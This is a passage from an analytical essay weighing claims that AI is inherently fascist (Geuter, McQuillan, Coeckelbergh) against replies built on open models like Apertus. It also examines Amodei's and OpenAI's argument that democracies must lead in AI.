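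Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, popularised the saying that the purpose of a system is what it does. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) he used it against organisations that claim a purpose they constantly fail to achieve. A safety policy, for example, doesn't prove that safety is a purpose of a factory that injures its workers every month. Applied to AI, the maxim is a good reason to judge a company by its contracts rather than its mission statement.

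Beer's illustrations of his maxim were partly jokes. The trains near his home in Wales were slow and noisy and had no smoking carriage, so he concluded that the railway's purpose was to stop him from travelling, working and smoking. He accepted that the observer supplies the purpose. A programmer who uses Claude to fix software and an Iranian dissident profiled by a security unit using it would therefore see different purposes in the same model, and the maxim gives no reason to treat either purpose as the model's true nature.

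flyingpenguin finds a contradiction in Geuter's admiration for Beer, who designed Project Cybersyn, a computer system for coordinating Chile's nationalised economy under the socialist president Salvador Allende. Cybersyn centralised information about a whole economy, much as critics fear AI will. If a system is what it does, Cybersyn was socialist because it served a socialist government, and its politics came from its operator.

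That conclusion goes slightly too far. For Beer, a system included people and institutions as well as machines, so the maxim implies that the politics lie in the whole arrangement, not in the operator alone. But this doesn't repair Geuter's argument, because the same model weights can be part of several arrangements. Geuter could answer that he means the AI industry as it exists, with its owners, investors and customers. But an argument against that industry wouldn't be enough to justify his proposal to destroy the technology.

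### Weaker claims by McQuillan and Coeckelbergh

Other critics link AI to fascism without calling it inherently fascist. In *Deep Learning and Human Disposability*, an essay adapted from his book *Resisting AI*, McQuillan (2022) argues that AI has an "inbuilt tendency" to create partial states of exception. The term "state of exception" comes from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and Nazi Party member, who held that the sovereign may suspend the law for the public good. McQuillan argues that an automated decision can have the force of law without any of the law's protections.

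In the process McQuillan describes, a model gives each person a score, an institution picks a cut-off, and people on the wrong side of it lose something, often without learning why. NarxCare, an American database, scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. It has counted drugs prescribed for sick pets, because vets write those prescriptions in the owner's name. Hospitals have refused painkillers to patients who needed them. McQuillan also describes Airbnb software that rates guests partly on whom they know.

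These are good examples of harm, but the institution is responsible for the missing right of appeal. McQuillan's main example is the no-fly list, which officials can compile from their own suspicions without any machine learning. AI does make such lists cheaper to produce and extends them to ordinary matters like holiday bookings. A hospital could still use NarxCare's score to start a conversation with the patient.

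McQuillan also points out that two Victorian eugenicists, Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, developed the statistics behind machine learning. This is weak evidence about AI's politics now, since researchers use the same statistics to detect racial discrimination. McQuillan wrote before ChatGPT's release, mostly about systems that classify people. His argument applies to language models mainly when an agency uses them for that purpose. One example is Mali's phone surveillance platform, where a language model writes the intelligence files.

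Unlike Geuter, McQuillan wants to take the technology over. He calls for workers' councils and people's assemblies to turn existing computing into "a machinery of the commons", though he leaves open how much of today's AI would remain.

In *Technofascism*, Coeckelbergh (2026) argues that digital technologies, their governance and their political setting "mirror features of fascism". He calls for resistance and for changes to both technology and government. A resemblance is easier to show than a necessary connection, but it supports weaker conclusions. Fuchs makes the conditional claim that an authoritarian digital capitalism "can turn into" digital fascism.

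| Writer | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Geuter | AI is fascist by nature | One working model without the fascist effects |
| McQuillan | AI tends to exclude people without appeal | Wide use by institutions whose appeals still work |
| Coeckelbergh | AI and its political setting mirror features of fascism | Evidence that the same features are common where there is no fascism |
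| Fuchs | Authoritarian digital capitalism can become digital fascism | Very little, since the claim is only about what could happen |

Evidence for a claim lower in the table doesn't establish the claims above it. For example, resemblances between Silicon Valley and historical fascism support Coeckelbergh's claim, but they don't show that a translation program in a Swiss hospital is fascist.

### The reply: a model can do without its company

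Some OSnews readers replied to Geuter that AI is a tool that both good and bad people can use. Winner argued against that view in his essay, and the atom bomb is a strong counterexample to it. Another reader pointed out that people apply the principle selectively, defending encryption as a neutral tool but not guns, or guns but not encryption.

flyingpenguin's reply is better because it accepts Winner's distinction. It agrees that some technologies deserve a ban whoever owns them, and gives minefields and cluster bombs as examples. It also considers Palantir fascist. But it argues that the leading AI companies concentrate power because of how investors finance and own them, and that a working model can exist without any of that. "The model does not need its lab," it concludes, whereas the bomb always needs the state.

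Its main example is Apertus, which Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released in September 2025 with the national supercomputing centre. The developers published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so anyone can download the model and run it without sending their questions to a company. flyingpenguin also mentions Pleias, a French company that trained its models on Common Corpus, a collection of text out of copyright or free to reuse.

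Apertus disproves the claim that AI can't exist outside the technology elite's control, because two public universities decided what it would learn and outsiders can check what they did. flyingpenguin therefore proposes public computing power and workers' control over how employers use AI. It compares this with the Amish, who may accept power from their own windmill but reject the public electricity grid because they object to depending on outsiders.

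### Data, computing power and dependence

The best answer to this reply comes from flyingpenguin's own account of the bomb. In 1961 the US Army introduced the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for three ordinary soldiers to fire, but its warhead still came from a secret and very expensive state industry. flyingpenguin concludes that governments can decentralise the bomb's distribution but not its production. Much the same is true of large language models, which millions of people can download and run but very few organisations can make.

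Apertus itself shows how much production takes. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That much computation is about 60 times Epoch AI's threshold for a large-scale model, but only about a third of what was used to train GPT-4 before March 2023. The training used thousands of Nvidia chips in a national supercomputer. A rich country can afford this, but a trade union or a town council can't. Even Switzerland had to buy the chips from an American company.

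In *The AI/Fascism Nexus*, a newsletter essay written just after Donald Trump's re-election, Alex (2024) asks how a technology that needs mass data collection, concentrated computing and enough electricity to revive old power stations could be "anything but authoritarian". Alex also cites Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the first chatbot and argued in 1976 that computers had arrived just in time to save American institutions from having to change. For example, a welfare office that can process twice as many claims by machine has less reason to ask whether its rules make sense.

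The answer also depends on training data. Running a model at home doesn't change what its developer trained into it, as Abeja's Japanese model showed. It also doesn't undo the collection of people's writing without their permission. Apertus does better on permission, because its developers left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their text. flyingpenguin calls the data "rights-clean", which is generous, since most people who publish on the web have never considered making such a request.

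The third part is dependence over time. A downloaded copy of Kimi will work indefinitely, but it will fall behind newer models, and its owner must wait for Moonshot to publish another. In the Amish comparison, a downloaded model is more like a battery that someone else charged than a windmill. OSnews's worry about users losing skills also applies to models run at home, since a student who stops learning to write depends on the model wherever it runs.

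These points weaken flyingpenguin's reply, but they don't show that Geuter's conclusion is right. Expensive production is not in itself authoritarian. Particle accelerators and vaccines also need large, specialised organisations, and democracies run them under public supervision. The bomb also requires secrecy, because anyone who learned how to make one could threaten a city, whereas the Swiss published their method for building an AI model.

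AI may become more like the bomb as models become more dangerous. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models. Models that can break into well-defended networks give any government a reason to decide who may use them. If that continues, the most capable AI might need something like the bomb's chain of command, while a model that drafts letters would not. Winner's argument would then apply to particular capabilities rather than to AI as a whole.

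Longo and Coeckelbergh describe a vocabulary from the sociologist Jenny Davis that fits the evidence better than labeling AI "neutral" or "fascist". Davis distinguishes technologies that demand or refuse an action from those that request, encourage, discourage or allow it. The cost of training AI encourages concentrated ownership. The low cost of analyzing text encourages surveillance, as Anthropic's reports from China, Iran and Mali suggest. Neither outcome is demanded by the technology, because laws and institutions can counteract these pressures.

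### The argument that democracies must lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees with part of this criticism but draws a different conclusion. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to inherently favour democracy and peace, and that it could make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He therefore proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use this lead to achieve military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its aims.

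The argument has three steps: powerful AI will give a large advantage to whoever has it first, authoritarian governments would use that advantage to entrench themselves and dominate others, and democracies are less likely to do so. The first two steps are plausible. Chinese police already use language models to write reports on dissidents, and a government with better models could watch more people with fewer staff.

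OpenAI makes a similar case in simpler terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the Washington Post in 2024 that the only options were an AI future led by the United States and its allies or an authoritarian one. In March 2025 the company told the White House that American AI built on democratic principles should prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's "autocratic, authoritarian AI". Officials have taken up the theme too. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned other governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes on technology would put their information infrastructure at risk.

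The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, argues in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that the AI industry uses the "arms race" with China to win government support and avoid regulation. OpenAI's submission to the White House fits this description, since it also asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted work. The charge fits Amodei less well, because he publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025. Anthropic does gain, however, when export controls hold back its Chinese competitors. The companies' warnings about China may still be correct even if the companies profit from them.

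Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, made a different objection in a 2024 reply to Amodei. He argued that a race to build AI that nobody yet knows how to control would endanger the winner as much as the loser. If he is right, being a democracy would not protect the winner. Amodei's strategy assumes that a lead would give democracies time to be careful, but the United States leads by roughly a few months, which isn't much time.

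The third step is the weakest. Amodei acknowledged in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that democratic governments and AI companies could also abuse powerful AI. He proposed that democracies use it for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. A month later, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic over its limits on surveillance and weapons. Alex had predicted in 2024 that Anthropic would probably follow other AI companies in embracing Trump. The dispute counts against that prediction, but it also shows how much the democratic argument depends on one company being willing to refuse the government.

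"Democratic AI" is also a loose label. When OpenAI launched a programme to build data centres abroad in May 2025, it defined the term partly as preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". The first partner it announced was the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy that bans political parties. OpenAI presents the programme as an alternative to authoritarian AI, and an Emirati data centre full of American chips may be better for Washington than one full of Huawei's, but greater American influence would not make the Emirates' use of AI accountable to the people who live there.

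Anthropic has faced the same problem with investors. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek money from Gulf states, and admitted that this would probably enrich dictators. He argued that Anthropic could not stay at the frontier without their money. This supports part of Geuter's case, since Amodei gave the cost of training as a reason to accept money from people he would rather not help.

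### Replacing "AI" with a particular model

Both arguments are easier to judge when applied to specific systems rather than to "AI" in general. The table checks some of their main premises against an American company's chatbot, a Chinese company's app, the Swiss public model, and a downloaded Chinese model.

| Premise | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's app | Apertus on a Swiss university's server | A small Qwen model on a home computer |
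|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few organisations could have trained it | True | True | True | True |
| A private company controls its answers | True | True, under the state's rules | False | Partly true: Alibaba trained it, but the user can retrain it |
| The host can record what people ask | True | True | True | Only the user can |
| Its developer must censor politics for a home market | False | True | False | True, and the training effects remain |
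| Voters can replace the government that has power over the host | True | False | True | Depends on where the user lives |
| It helps its country keep a lead at the frontier | True | True for China, which trails | False | Hardly |

The only premise that holds for all four is that few organisations could have trained the model. That premise supports a demand for public supercomputers or stricter competition law, but it falls far short of justifying the destruction of AI. Geuter's other premises are strongest for American companies with military customers and close ties to the Trump administration. People can use contracts and court records to argue about whether Palantir serves an authoritarian project. There is no comparable evidence that Apertus does, though a police force could download it without telling anyone.

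The same substitution is also a problem for the companies' argument. Apertus comes from a country with regular referendums, and its developers published how they made it, so it can be called "democratic" at least as fairly as ChatGPT can. Yet it adds nothing to the democracies' lead because it is well behind the best models. In practice, the argument that "democracies must lead" is an argument for a few American companies. It may still be sound, but its supporters have to defend those companies' power and customers rather than democracy in general.

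A model's national origin does little to determine how it is used. People working for security agencies in Mali and China, for example, used Claude, an American model. Keeping AI democratic in those cases would have required control over customers, and an American lead over China would not have helped.

A teacher in Taipei who runs Qwen on a home computer keeps their questions private, but the model may still produce a worksheet that describes Taiwan as an inalienable part of China.
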